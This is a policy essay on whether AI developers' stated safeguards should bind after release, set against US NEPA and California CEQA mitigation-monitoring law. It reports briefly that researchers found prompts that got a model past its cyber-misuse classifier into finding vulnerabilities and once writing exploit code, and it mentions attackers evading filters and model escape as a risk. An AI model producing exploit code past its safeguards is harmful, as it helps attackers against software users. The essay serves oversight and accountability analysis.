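# Whether AI developers' stated safeguards should become binding conditions after a model is released

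## How a stated safeguard can come to bind

Developers of large AI models publish documents about the risks of each new model and their safeguards against them, such as filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, or monitoring of how people use the model. Environmental law has a broader term, mitigation measure, for any step meant to avoid, reduce or compensate for a harm that a review has identified. Under some environmental laws, an authority that approves a pipeline or a housing estate can turn the mitigation measures in the approval into duties, which it can monitor and enforce for years afterwards. Whether AI safeguards should be treated the same way depends in part on how far a developer's statements already bind it.

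Suppose a developer releases a model and describes a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a filter is usually a classifier, a small automated system that monitors the exchange between user and model and stops the answer when it detects a harmful request. Three months later, the developer weakens the filter because customers complain that it interferes with ordinary programming. The developer may have broken the law, or it may not even have to notify anyone, depending on where it described the filter and which rules apply there.

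Developers change such filters after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because the order barred foreign nationals and it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, leading it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The company said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce those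 false alarms. The July change made the filter stricter, but the refinement would let more requests through, and users have little way to tell whether a filter has become more accurate or weaker.

### Release documents, safety frameworks and decision documents

In a release document, a developer describes the risks and safeguards of the model it is releasing. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, Google DeepMind often uses the name model card, and New York's new AI statute calls for transparency reports. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces the form to a 2019 proposal for model cards, short notes on a trained model's intended use, performance and limits. In a system card, which is broader, the developer explains what the model can do, how it tested for dangerous abilities, how it classified the risk, which safeguards are in place and why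 it judged the release acceptable.

The evidence in these cards varies in quality. It includes measurements such as the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, testers' accounts of how they made the model fail, and bare statements that an internal board reviewed the release. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported that more than fifty experts had taken part in testing and assessment, and it admitted that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. This information is useful to researchers, but most of a system card describes work done before release, so the card contains few commitments about what the developer will keep doing afterwards.

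The developer also writes the system card, runs most of the tests in it and decides when to revise it. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) bases its proposal for documenting AI services on a similar document from other industries, the supplier's declaration of conformity. These declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier does its own testing. But the supplier declares that its product meets a standard or technical regulation that someone else usually wrote, while in system cards developers mostly measure their models against their own policies.

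That policy is the safety framework, a standing document that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards across all of a developer's models. Sixteen companies promised to publish documents of this kind under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares several of these frameworks. Their common parts are a list of dangers, capability thresholds, safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold, an internal review, and disclosure rules.

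Under its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI tracks models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff write one report on whether a model has reached a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work well enough. A model at the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the remaining risk, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk. The framework may therefore be the reason a cyber filter exists, but OpenAI's executives decide how effective it must be.

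A decision document is the official record in which an authority approves a project and sets the terms. One example is the record of decision that concludes a full federal environmental review in the United States. A term in such a document becomes a binding condition if the authority can enforce it and the project owner cannot drop it on its own. An AI developer, by contrast, can revise its own release document by uploading a new version. OpenAI now presents some of its system cards on a web hub, and Samadi observes that this makes them easier to navigate but leaves open how earlier claims will be preserved.

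### Five degrees of legal force

A stated safeguard can have anything from no legal force to a great deal. The filter shows the range:

1. A bare statement: the developer writes in a system card that its model blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and it may weaken the filter the next day without answering to anyone.
2. A statement that is unlawful if misleading: the developer weakens the filter but goes on advertising it at full strength, and a consumer-protection authority sues over the advertisement.
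3. A duty to follow one's own published plan: the developer's safety framework includes a filter for every model with strong cyber abilities, a statute obliges the developer to keep to its framework, and the state fines it for switching the filter off.
4. A condition attached to an approval: an authority permits the release on the term that the filter stops a stated share of test attacks, and the developer needs the authority's consent to lower that share.
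5. A standard set by law whatever the developer promised: a statute obliges every large developer to block such requests, including a developer that never mentioned a filter.

The biggest step on this scale is from the published plan to the approval condition. A law against misleading statements requires a developer's statements to match the facts, so the developer can comply by changing the statements. A duty to follow a published plan is firmer, but unless the law also restricts revisions, the developer can revise the plan first and then weaken the filter. Both rules also give a cautious company a reason to promise less, because a vague sentence is hard to breach. Under approval conditions and legal standards, the developer no longer decides the content of the obligation, but a public authority has to know enough about cyber filters to write a sensible term.

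American practice is mostly at the lower end. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) describes a federal administration that has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, among them the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties, listed in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their frameworks, issue transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance.

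A general legal standard for safeguards is still a proposal in California. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended that the state, rather than the companies themselves, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*). The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them (UA.News, 2026, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

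### Five questions to put to any safeguard

Even a legally enforceable term may not keep the filter in place, because the term may be too vague to breach or nobody may be checking for breaches. Five further questions apply equally to pipelines and models.

An inspector could not test "strong protections against cyber misuse" because the phrase is too imprecise. Anthropic's figure for the new Fable 5 classifier is much better, since an outsider with access could repeat the test. But the figure covers only one known technique, so a developer could fully comply with a condition worded that way while attackers used a different technique.

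A monitoring program specifies who checks each measure, when, against what standard, and to whom they report. AI developers do much of this checking themselves, though outsiders sometimes test safeguards too. For example, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong". But a test around the time of relaunch cannot detect changes the developer makes later.

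Who receives the reports matters more for a cyber filter than for most environmental measures, because a public list of the filter's gaps would help attackers. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) draws on the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were to share further detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. California's recommendations are stricter about this further sharing. According to UA.News, licensed independent verifiers would test the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

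The amendment procedure is the set of rules for changing or dropping a measure after approval or publication. These rules should allow some changes, because a total ban would have kept in place the classifier that Amazon's researchers got past. The important questions are whose consent a change needs, whether tightening and loosening follow the same rules, and whether outsiders can still see the old version.

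The last question is what remedy follows a breach. Under the RAISE Act, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer at the act's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. An order to restore the filter might do more than a fine. California's recommendations include a power to halt a model immediately, with court review afterward, but this requires compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model, so it is unlikely to cover a filter that has become somewhat less effective.

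### Where the comparison with environmental review comes from

Scholars proposed borrowing from environmental law before system cards existed. Selbst (2017), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, argued that police departments should write an "algorithmic impact statement" before they adopt software that predicts crime. He modeled it on the environmental impact statement required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US federal law of 1969. A department would compare reasonable alternatives, including not buying the software, take public comments on a draft, and set out measures to mitigate the harm to affected communities. It would have to do this before the project began, because officials who have already spent the money consider how to proceed rather than whether to proceed.

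Selbst's example of mitigation also shows why a plan may not be enough. Chicago originally planned to send help from social services to people on a list that an algorithm had marked as likely to be involved in crime, but it used the list for closer surveillance instead. Selbst saw a related weakness in NEPA. Because the law is procedural, an agency may identify a harm, ignore it and proceed. He therefore wanted courts to review the substance of a department's choices as well as the procedure, without simply replacing the department's judgment with their own.

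The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* extended the model to public agencies in general, drawing on environmental policy as well as privacy and data-protection law. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied the history of such assessments and concluded that institutions construct "impacts" in order to identify and reduce harm. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "human impact statement" that includes a substantive commitment against discrimination, drawn in part from California's environmental legislation. Much of this work concerned unfair automated decisions, and the proposals do not show that the same tools would suit a different sort of measure, such as a filter against cyberattacks.

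Legal scholars have since described impact assessment as a design that lawmakers can reuse in different fields. On this view, the report is only the middle of the process. Someone must then decide whether the project goes ahead, the owner must carry out the plan, and there must be monitoring, a remedy for failure and a rule for when to assess again. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) contains a similar lesson from environmental practice, that the structure of accountability matters more than the prescribed content of the document. If that is right, longer system cards would not by themselves make safeguards more binding.

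The comparison is weakest at the point of decision, because an environmental authority approves a project beforehand and can refuse, while most AI releases need no approval. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would let the US government review its models before release. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, described the executive order behind this arrangement as voluntary. By late July officials were reportedly close to a final framework, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, found it unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. As of November, bills in Congress to require evaluation before deployment had not become law.

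Even Anthropic's own draft federal statute would not require prior approval. Baker Botts (2026), in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Export controls stopped Fable 5 faster than this process would, but the government imposed them after release, and they restricted who could use the model without setting requirements for its filter.

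The lack of a required approval matters more for legal force than the fact that software changes faster than a pipeline. When no permission is needed, an authority cannot demand a safeguard in return for it or record the safeguard in a decision document. A safeguard for an AI model then has to get its legal force from another source. A statute may hold the developer to its published framework, a regulator may accept a commitment the developer offers and make it enforceable, or the regulator and developer may agree on a consent order, a settlement that imposes continuing duties with penalties for breach.

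## The record of decision in United States federal environmental review

When a US agency reviews a project under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the review ends in a decision to which the agency can attach terms. Most AI releases have no such step. But NEPA imposes no general duty to carry out the mitigation measures that an agency describes. These measures are binding only if a regulation, a permit, a funding agreement or another statute makes them so, and in 2025 the federal government removed the most important regulation that did.

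### From assessment to permit

NEPA covers federal agencies' own actions and many private projects that they fund or permit, such as a company's construction on federal land. The agency first decides how thorough its review must be. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) summarizes the Act as Congress amended it in 2023. Under the amended Act, agencies can exclude categories of action that normally have no significant effect. If an action's effects are probably not significant, or are not yet known, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a relatively short study. If the assessment shows no significant effects, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. A major federal action that will significantly affect the environment needs a much longer environmental impact statement.

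After an environmental impact statement is complete, the agency issues a record of decision. Under 1978 regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, the agency had to name the alternatives it had considered, state whether it had adopted all practicable means of avoiding or reducing the harm, and explain why if it had not. The agency may issue the permit, lease or grant at the same time or later, and sometimes a different agency issues it.

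Mitigation can enter at several of these steps. The Council on Environmental Quality's guidance to agencies, *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring* (2011), distinguishes measures that are part of the project's design, such as routine storm water control on a building site, from measures the agency studies as alternatives during the review. A measure studied as an alternative is only an option until the agency commits to it in the decision document. It becomes enforceable against a private company when the agency also writes it into the permit or grant.

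### What the Act requires and what the 1978 regulations added

The Supreme Court set the limits of NEPA in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Its impact statement predicted harm to air quality and a herd of mule deer. It also described measures that might reduce the harm, many of which only state and county authorities could take. An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service needed a fully developed mitigation plan before granting the permit.

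The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail so that readers can judge how severe the effects will be, but NEPA does not require it to have a complete mitigation plan or to carry one out. The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided, after a proper review, that the benefits of skiing justified losing the entire herd.

The 1978 regulations went further. Section 1505.2 required a monitoring and enforcement program, where applicable, for any mitigation in a record of decision. Under section 1505.3, mitigation that an agency had committed to as part of its decision "shall be implemented". This was consistent with *Robertson*, which concerned whether an agency has to promise mitigation at all, because section 1505.3 applied once the agency had chosen to do so.

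An agency could therefore avoid the duty by committing to nothing, but it had to explain in a public record why it had rejected practicable measures. An AI developer that leaves a possible safeguard out of its system card usually does not have to explain the omission.

### How the duty reaches a private company

NEPA and the 1978 regulations applied to federal agencies, so a ski company that ignored a promise in an impact statement would have broken neither. Section 1505.3 therefore required the lead agency to include appropriate conditions in its grants, permits and other approvals, and to make funding depend on mitigation. For example, if a Forest Service permit requires a resort to close certain runs while deer migrate, a company that keeps them open breaches the permit, and the Forest Service can act under the laws that govern national forests.

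An agency can write mitigation conditions during NEPA review, but it needs authority from other statutes to enforce them. Several commenters objected that the Council on Environmental Quality's guidance was turning a procedural law into a substantive one. In reply, the Council's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) pointed to each agency's underlying authority, meaning the statutes under which it already funds or permits projects. That authority allows an agency to require mitigation, monitor it and correct failures.

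A funding condition is the easier of the two to apply to AI, because it does not depend on a law requiring approval of releases. A federal agency that buys access to a model could require a cyber filter in the contract. But the requirement would expire with the contract and might cover only the version of the model that the government uses.

### A finding that rests on a promise

An impact statement can take years, so an applicant gains a great deal if the agency can stop at the shorter assessment. The agency can do this by issuing a mitigated finding of no significant impact, in which it accepts that the project could do significant harm but concludes that promised measures will keep the harm below the legal threshold.

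Suppose a quarry would drain a wetland, but the company promises to maintain the water level. The agency relies on that promise and does not prepare an impact statement. If the company then lets the wetland dry out, the project has the effect that should have triggered a full review.

In 1981 the Council on Environmental Quality suggested that mitigation developed at the assessment stage did not remove the need for an impact statement. Agencies increasingly relied on such mitigation anyway, and in 2011 the Council approved the practice where the review produced enforceable measures. It told agencies not to rely on a measure unless they had the legal authority, and could expect the resources, to ensure it was carried out. An agency could disclose that money for a measure might run out, assess the consequences and proceed, unless the measure was essential to a mitigated finding.

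An unkept mitigation promise undermines the finding but does not automatically cancel the approval. The Council on Environmental Quality agreed that failed mitigation "calls into question the basis" for the finding, but it did not require agencies to restart the review. It said that an agency with decisions still to make about the project should consider a supplementary review. Otherwise, it suggested only that reviews of similar projects should take the failure into account. In the quarry example, the wetland might have no protection left except a permit condition.

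The Army had a stricter rule, which the Council on Environmental Quality described as a model. Army regulations made mitigation legally binding when a finding of no significant impact depended on it. If the measures were not carried out, and significant harm could reasonably be expected as a result, the Army had to announce and prepare the full impact statement that the promised mitigation had allowed it to avoid.

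AI developers reason similarly when they release a model above a capability threshold on the grounds that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. If a developer later weakens the cyber filter, its original risk assessment no longer describes the product. Under a rule like the Army's, the developer would have to repeat the assessment with the weaker filter, even if nobody could yet point to an attack the change had allowed.

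### What the Council asked for in 2011

Complaints about monitoring had reached the Council long before it issued the guidance. Its annual report for 1987–1988 had promised advice on mitigated findings. At a regional meeting on NEPA reform, several panelists said that those responsible for monitoring mitigation "are rarely identified or easily held accountable". Participants at another meeting listed the need for a way to enforce monitoring and mitigation commitments among the five matters most in need of attention. These people worked with the law, but their views do not show how often mitigation measures failed. Inspections of a Canadian pipeline and English housing provide better evidence of that.

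The Council on Environmental Quality asked agencies to give each commitment a measurable standard or expected result, a start date and a duration, so that someone could check it. Agencies should also identify who was responsible. If an agency funded or permitted the project, it should make the commitment a condition of the grant or permit and include penalties where the law allowed.

The Council also distinguished implementation monitoring, which checks whether a measure has been carried out, from effectiveness monitoring, which checks whether it works. For a cyber filter, implementation monitoring would establish whether the filter is running on every product the developer promised to protect, and effectiveness monitoring would establish how many attacks it stops. A developer could pass the first check for years while attackers learned to evade the filter.

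The Council recommended measuring conditions before the project begins, to help judge whether mitigation works. The Army's guidelines added repeatable technical measurements and a control, so that staff could separate the effect of the mitigation from other changes. To test a filter in a similar way, a developer would run the same attacks on the model with the filter on and off, and repeat them after each update. Without the comparison, a low rate of successful attacks might only mean that the model was bad at hacking.

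Under the guidance, a permit holder could do its own monitoring as long as the agency set up clear oversight and kept final responsibility. Outside experts should have no financial interest in carrying out the plans. The Council also encouraged agencies to publish monitoring results but allowed them to withhold sensitive details, such as the location of sacred sites.

The guidance called for monitoring in "important cases" but left agencies to identify them by considering matters such as human health, protected species, public controversy and the intensity of the expected harm. California's environmental law, by contrast, requires monitoring or reporting for the measures an agency adopts. The federal guidance was also not legally enforceable, as the Council stated in a footnote.

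Funding for mitigation was a recurring concern. The Army's regulations stated that "unless money is actually budgeted and manpower assigned, the mitigation does not exist." An Army project could not proceed until its mitigation had the necessary resources or the review had addressed the shortage.

### Who can sue over a broken commitment

NEPA does not create a right to sue, so people challenge an agency's review under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on federal agencies. They must show that the agency's conduct harms a concrete interest of theirs, such as their use of the affected land. They can ask a court to set aside an unlawful decision or to compel an action the agency has unlawfully withheld. People who want an agency to carry out neglected mitigation usually need an order compelling it to act.

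*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) made it hard to get a court order forcing a federal agency to do what it said it would. The Bureau of Land Management had written in a land use plan that it would monitor off-road vehicles in part of Utah. An environmental group sued, arguing that the Bureau had not done so, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and that a land use plan mostly describes what the agency intends to do if money and other priorities allow. A statement that the agency "will" do something is not enough unless the plan clearly makes it a binding commitment.

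The Court also reasoned that if every sentence in a plan were enforceable, the Bureau would write much vaguer plans, and the public would learn less about the Bureau's intentions.

After *Norton*, a court can still stop an action that contradicts a plan, because the statute for those lands requires the Bureau to manage them in accordance with its plans. An earlier case involved an action that contradicted a record of decision. In 1994 two federal agencies adopted the Northwest Forest Plan through a record of decision that required surveys for certain species before logging. In *Oregon Natural Resources Council Action v. United States Forest Service* (1999), a federal court held that the agencies had broken this requirement by letting timber sales go ahead without the surveys. The record required a specific act before a specific event, and other legislation required the Forest Service to follow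 its plans.

A prediction in an impact statement is much weaker than a commitment in the record of decision. In *Noe v. Metropolitan Atlanta Rapid Transit Authority* (1981), a resident complained that construction of a transit line was louder than the impact statement had predicted. The appeals court held that the National Environmental Policy Act gave the resident no right to sue over the difference.

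If a private company violates a permit condition, the agency normally decides whether to act, and courts seldom force it to. Some statutes let citizens sue the company directly. The Clean Water Act, for example, allows this when a company violates its discharge permit.

*Norton* concerns suits against federal agencies, but it is also useful for drafting AI safeguards. A developer that promises to "monitor misuse and improve the filter over time" has stated an intention. To commit to a specific act at a specific time, it could promise to run a named set of attacks before each update and to withhold the update if more than a stated share succeed.

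### The changes from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Council turned much of its earlier advice on monitoring into a rule. An agency had to prepare a monitoring and compliance plan if its analysis relied on mitigation that it then adopted in its decision document. The plan had to describe the mitigation, the responsible parties, the timetable, the funding, the standard for compliance and the consequences of falling short. The rule took effect in July 2024 and lasted about nine months.

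In November 2024, a federal appeals court concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding regulations, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order behind the Council's NEPA regulations and told the Council to propose rescinding them. The Council's interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), removed them with effect from 11 April 2025, including sections 1505.2 and 1505.3 and the new monitoring rule.

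The Council on Environmental Quality made the removal final on 8 January 2026. It relied on the president's order rather than on *Marin Audubon*, reasoning that NEPA gives it only an advisory role and that its power to bind other agencies therefore ended when the president revoked the 1977 order. In 1989 the Council's chairman had asked Congress to put that power into a statute, because rules that rested on an executive order would always be open to challenge, but Congress never did. The federal arrangement for reviewing AI models before release also rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke.

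In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned crude oil railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable conclusions in its NEPA review. Opponents of a project will therefore find it harder to persuade a court that an agency was too optimistic about mitigation. The decision does not weaken conditions already in a permit, because those conditions depend on the statute under which the permit was issued.

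Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Many agencies replaced theirs in the summer of 2025. The Navy and the Air Force withdrew their separate regulations when the Defense Department issued procedures for the whole department, and the Army's model regulation was part of the same overhaul. In September 2025 the Council issued further guidance with a template for agency procedures. The guidance is nonbinding (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, 2026). No general federal regulation now requires an agency to implement the mitigation it has promised. An agency may still have that duty under its own procedures or another statute, so the duty can vary from one project to the next.

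The 2011 guidance was not part of the regulations that the Council removed, but it survives at most as advice. Much of its mandatory language restated sections 1505.2 and 1505.3, which no longer exist. Agencies can choose whether to follow its recommendations on measurable standards and effectiveness monitoring.

### The Guam military buildup

The military buildup on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, shows what a record of decision could achieve while the 1978 regulations were in force. The Department of the Navy and Department of the Army's *Record of Decision for Guam and CNMI Military Relocation* (2010) approved facilities for about 8,600 Marines and 9,000 dependents who were to move from Okinawa, Japan. The impact statement predicted a peak of 79,178 additional people in 2014, including construction workers and other newcomers. The island's water and sewage systems already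 fell short of regulatory requirements.

The Defense Department listed the mitigation measures that it "commits to implement and fund". One fairly precise measure, called force flow, was that military personnel and their families would not move to Guam until the facilities they needed were complete. The departments estimated that this would lower the peak to 59,173 people and delay it to 2015. An outsider could check the promise by comparing arrivals with completed facilities.

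Under a looser measure, adaptive program management, the Defense Department would slow or reorder construction before the extra population overloaded the island's infrastructure. A new Civil-Military Coordination Council would recommend when to do this, but the department promised only to take part and to consider the advice. A critic would have had trouble showing that the department had to slow construction on a particular day.

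The record also shows how much an agency may leave unmitigated. Noise barriers at the proposed firing ranges would still have left 50 homes with significant noise, and the departments considered it infeasible to reduce the low-frequency sound of hand grenades. They dropped some measures from the impact statement because the Defense Department had no authority to pay for them. Guam needed an estimated $1.3 billion of water and sewage work within five years, and federal agencies were still looking for about $700 million of that amount.

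Section 1505.3 gave the commitments in the record their general legal force. Some also had force under other laws, because the departments included terms from an agreement under historic preservation law and from biological opinions under the Endangered Species Act, in which federal wildlife agencies assess a project's effects on protected species. For the remaining measures, the Navy both made the decision and was the main owner of the project. No separate permitting authority was there to enforce these measures, so they were not binding conditions in the full sense.

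The Navy also did most of the checking. Its guidance assigned this work to the installations, the project's proponents and their environmental offices. The Navy published a Mitigation Monitoring and Tracking Plan for the design and construction of each project. The environmental team on Guam consists of employees of the Navy's engineering command, according to Marine Corps Base Camp Blaz's *2024 SECDEF Award Nomination* (2024). The nomination equates the team's success with "the timely relocation of Marines". Staff with that goal have a reason to avoid findings that would delay construction. An AI developer's safety testers can face similar pressure before a planned release.

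The commitments could change in two ways. The Navy called its tracking plan a "dynamic document" and expected to revise it as work progressed. It made a larger change to the relocation through a supplementary impact statement and a second record of decision in 2015, which approved moving substantially fewer Marines, according to the notice in Justia's *Department of the Navy September 17, 2015* (2015). If AI safeguards followed the same approach, a developer could adjust a filter's detection rules under a tracking plan, but would need a new public decision before removing the filter or offering the model to a much wider group.

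The clearest sign of outside enforcement on Guam comes from the Endangered Species Act, which lets private citizens sue after giving notice. Marine Corps Base Camp Blaz's *Environmental Program* page lists yearly reports on the relocation's biological opinion from 2016 to 2023, along with the Navy's July 2022 reply to a notice of intent to sue under that act. It lists no similar series for the population and water measures, though the base does not claim the collection is complete. A resident worried about the water supply could not have relied on the Endangered Species Act and would have had to persuade a court, despite *Norton*, that slowing construction was a specific action the Navy had bound itself to take.

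## California's mitigation monitoring and reporting programs

California requires by statute the mitigation monitoring that the federal government asked for only in regulations and guidance. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), a 1970 law, a state or local agency that relies on mitigation to approve a project must also adopt a program to check that the mitigation happens. Some projects need approval under both CEQA and federal law. For the Sites Reservoir in northern California, the local Sites Project Authority and the federal Bureau of Reclamation used a joint environmental report. The authority's *Mitigation Monitoring and Reporting Program* (2023) explains that the authority had to adopt a monitoring program because it had identified potentially significant harm, while the Bureau would make its own choice in a later record of decision.

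CEQA is also stricter than federal law about mitigation itself. A federal agency may describe a harm and proceed without mitigating it, but a California agency may not approve a project with significant effects without adopting feasible measures that would substantially lessen them. If significant effects remain, the agency may approve the project only if it finds that the benefits outweigh them. In *Sierra Club v. County of Fresno*, Justice Chin described one such finding, in which the county reasoned that a development would advance its policies on urban growth.

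### What section 21081.6 requires

The legislature passed the monitoring requirement in 1988 as AB 3180, which added section 21081.6 to the state's Public Resources Code. The Planning Report (1989) reported that people had called it the third major milestone in California's environmental planning, after CEQA and a 1972 court decision that interpreted the act broadly. Courts have since said the requirement is meant to ensure that agencies carry out feasible measures, so that these are not "merely adopted and then neglected or disregarded".

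The section now imposes two main duties. The agency must adopt a monitoring or reporting program "designed to ensure compliance during project implementation". It must also make the mitigation measures "fully enforceable through permit conditions, agreements, or other measures". When the project is itself a plan or regulation, there is no permit to attach conditions to, so the agency writes the measures into it.

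These duties also cover projects that avoid a full environmental impact report (EIR) because of promised mitigation. The City of San José's *Mitigation Monitoring & Reporting* page states that the city needs a program whenever it adopts a "mitigated negative declaration", California's counterpart to the federal mitigated finding of no significant impact. If a quarry company avoided a full EIR by promising to maintain a wetland's water level, someone would therefore be assigned to check that level.

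The California Code of Regulations' *Mitigation Monitoring or Reporting* section lets an agency delegate the checking of mitigation measures, but the agency remains responsible for ensuring that they are carried out. The law lets an agency choose between monitoring, which is continuing or periodic oversight, and reporting, which is a written review of compliance. Some local governments want both. One ordinance, published in the online municipal code library eCode360, is based on the assumption that monitoring is of little use without reports, which in turn need to be verified to be useful.

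CEQA gives agencies no new powers to enforce mitigation. As under federal law, they have to use powers from other statutes, such as a city's power to withhold a building permit or refuse a subdivision of land.

### A monitoring program in practice: Lincoln Place

Many agencies set out their programs as tables, with a row for each measure. The redevelopment of Lincoln Place, a complex of 795 apartments in the Venice district of Los Angeles, had conditions precise enough to fill such rows. The developer proposed in 1991 to demolish the complex and build condominiums, townhouses and low-income apartments over ten years. In 2002 the city approved the plan and put the mitigation measures into the map that authorized the subdivision. Two of the conditions protected the existing tenants:

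| Measure | Responsible party | Timing | Performance standard | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation plan | Owner | Before each demolition or building permit | Each household may choose a comparable or better vacant unit on the site, with free moving and no extra rent | City housing department approves the plan and receives a yearly summary of relocations |
| Notice to tenants | Owner | At least 180 days before demolition | Written notice, with an explanation of relocation rights | Owner files a city form signed by each evicted tenant |

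A tenant could choose other benefits instead, such as a relocation payment. The city defined an "existing household" as a tenant who had lived there for at least 12 months when the project received final approval. An inspector could therefore have identified who qualified, asked for the signed forms and counted them.

These measures began as voluntary promises. In 1995 the developer, seeking the city's approval, wrote that it would displace no tenant against their will and noted that no city policy required such commitments. The city then recorded them as conditions. By the time the conditions mattered, the apartment company AIMCO had taken over the project and was bound by them too.

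The city also required the owner to photograph and draw the old buildings before demolition and to offer them for sale, so a buyer could move them. In 2003 the owner applied to demolish five buildings without doing either. It argued that this demolition was a separate project, and the city agreed and issued the permits. The buildings were demolished before the appeal was decided.

In *Lincoln Place Tenants Association v. City of Los Angeles* (2005), the California Court of Appeal called the distinction between the two projects "disingenuous at best" and held the permits invalid. "Mitigating conditions are not mere expressions of hope," it wrote. The court also upheld the city's view that the complex was not a significant historical resource, but the owner still had to photograph the buildings because the city had made this a condition of approval and had not lawfully removed it. If conditions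 applied to a named model, AI developers could draw a similar distinction by releasing a slightly altered version under a new name and treating it as a different product.

AIMCO also began emptying the complex. A consultant it hired in 2004 arranged for 250 tenants to leave under voluntary agreements, but many of them later said nobody had offered them another apartment on the site. In March 2005 the company began serving eviction notices on the rest under the Ellis Act, a state law that lets landlords leave the rental business. The tenants said none of them had received the required city form, and the court found no sign that AIMCO had kept the relocation records.

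The California Court of Appeal's *Lincoln Place Tenants Association v. City of Los Angeles* (2007) opinion found that the city had failed to monitor compliance. It rejected the city's claims that it had not known about the evictions and could not have stopped them. AIMCO had filed its notices with the city, which should have prompted questions, and the city could have gone to court. The judges ordered the city to enforce the conditions and barred AIMCO from evicting the remaining tenants until the company complied or the city lawfully amended the conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Court victory for tenants in a long battle* reported that tenant advocates across the city welcomed the ruling, but only 13 tenants were still living in the complex.

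The conditions were about as clear as such conditions can be, and they eventually held up in court. But they did little for most of the tenants, because the city did not ask for the forms and yearly summaries that would have revealed the problem in time.

### Vague and postponed measures

Other measures fail because nobody has committed to carry them out. In *Federation of Hillside and Canyon Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2000), the city had adopted a long-term framework for growth and found that a set of transportation measures would reduce the resulting traffic. But the city admitted it did not know whether it could pay for them. The Court of Appeal held that the evidence did not support the city's finding, because the city had not made the measures a condition of new development or otherwise ensured that anyone would carry them out.

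CEB, a California legal publisher, advises drafters to distinguish verifiable obligations from aspirational language. "The builder will seek to limit noise" is aspirational because a builder could do almost nothing and still claim to have tried.

CEQA also generally bars an agency from approving a project on the understanding that someone will study the harm and devise a remedy later. If the agency did so, the public could not comment on the remedy before the decision, and the agency would give up its strongest bargaining position, the power to refuse approval.

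The agency may leave details until later only if settling them during the review is impractical. It must still commit itself to the mitigation, adopt a specific performance standard, and identify the kinds of action that could feasibly meet it. A condition that the builder "prepare a noise plan acceptable to the planning director" would probably fail this test. The agency would do better to set a maximum noise level at the nearest house and let the builder choose later between barriers, quieter machines and shorter working hours.

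This approach would suit AI safeguards because their technical details change often. A condition could set the share of test attacks that a cyber filter must stop and leave the developer free to redesign the filter.

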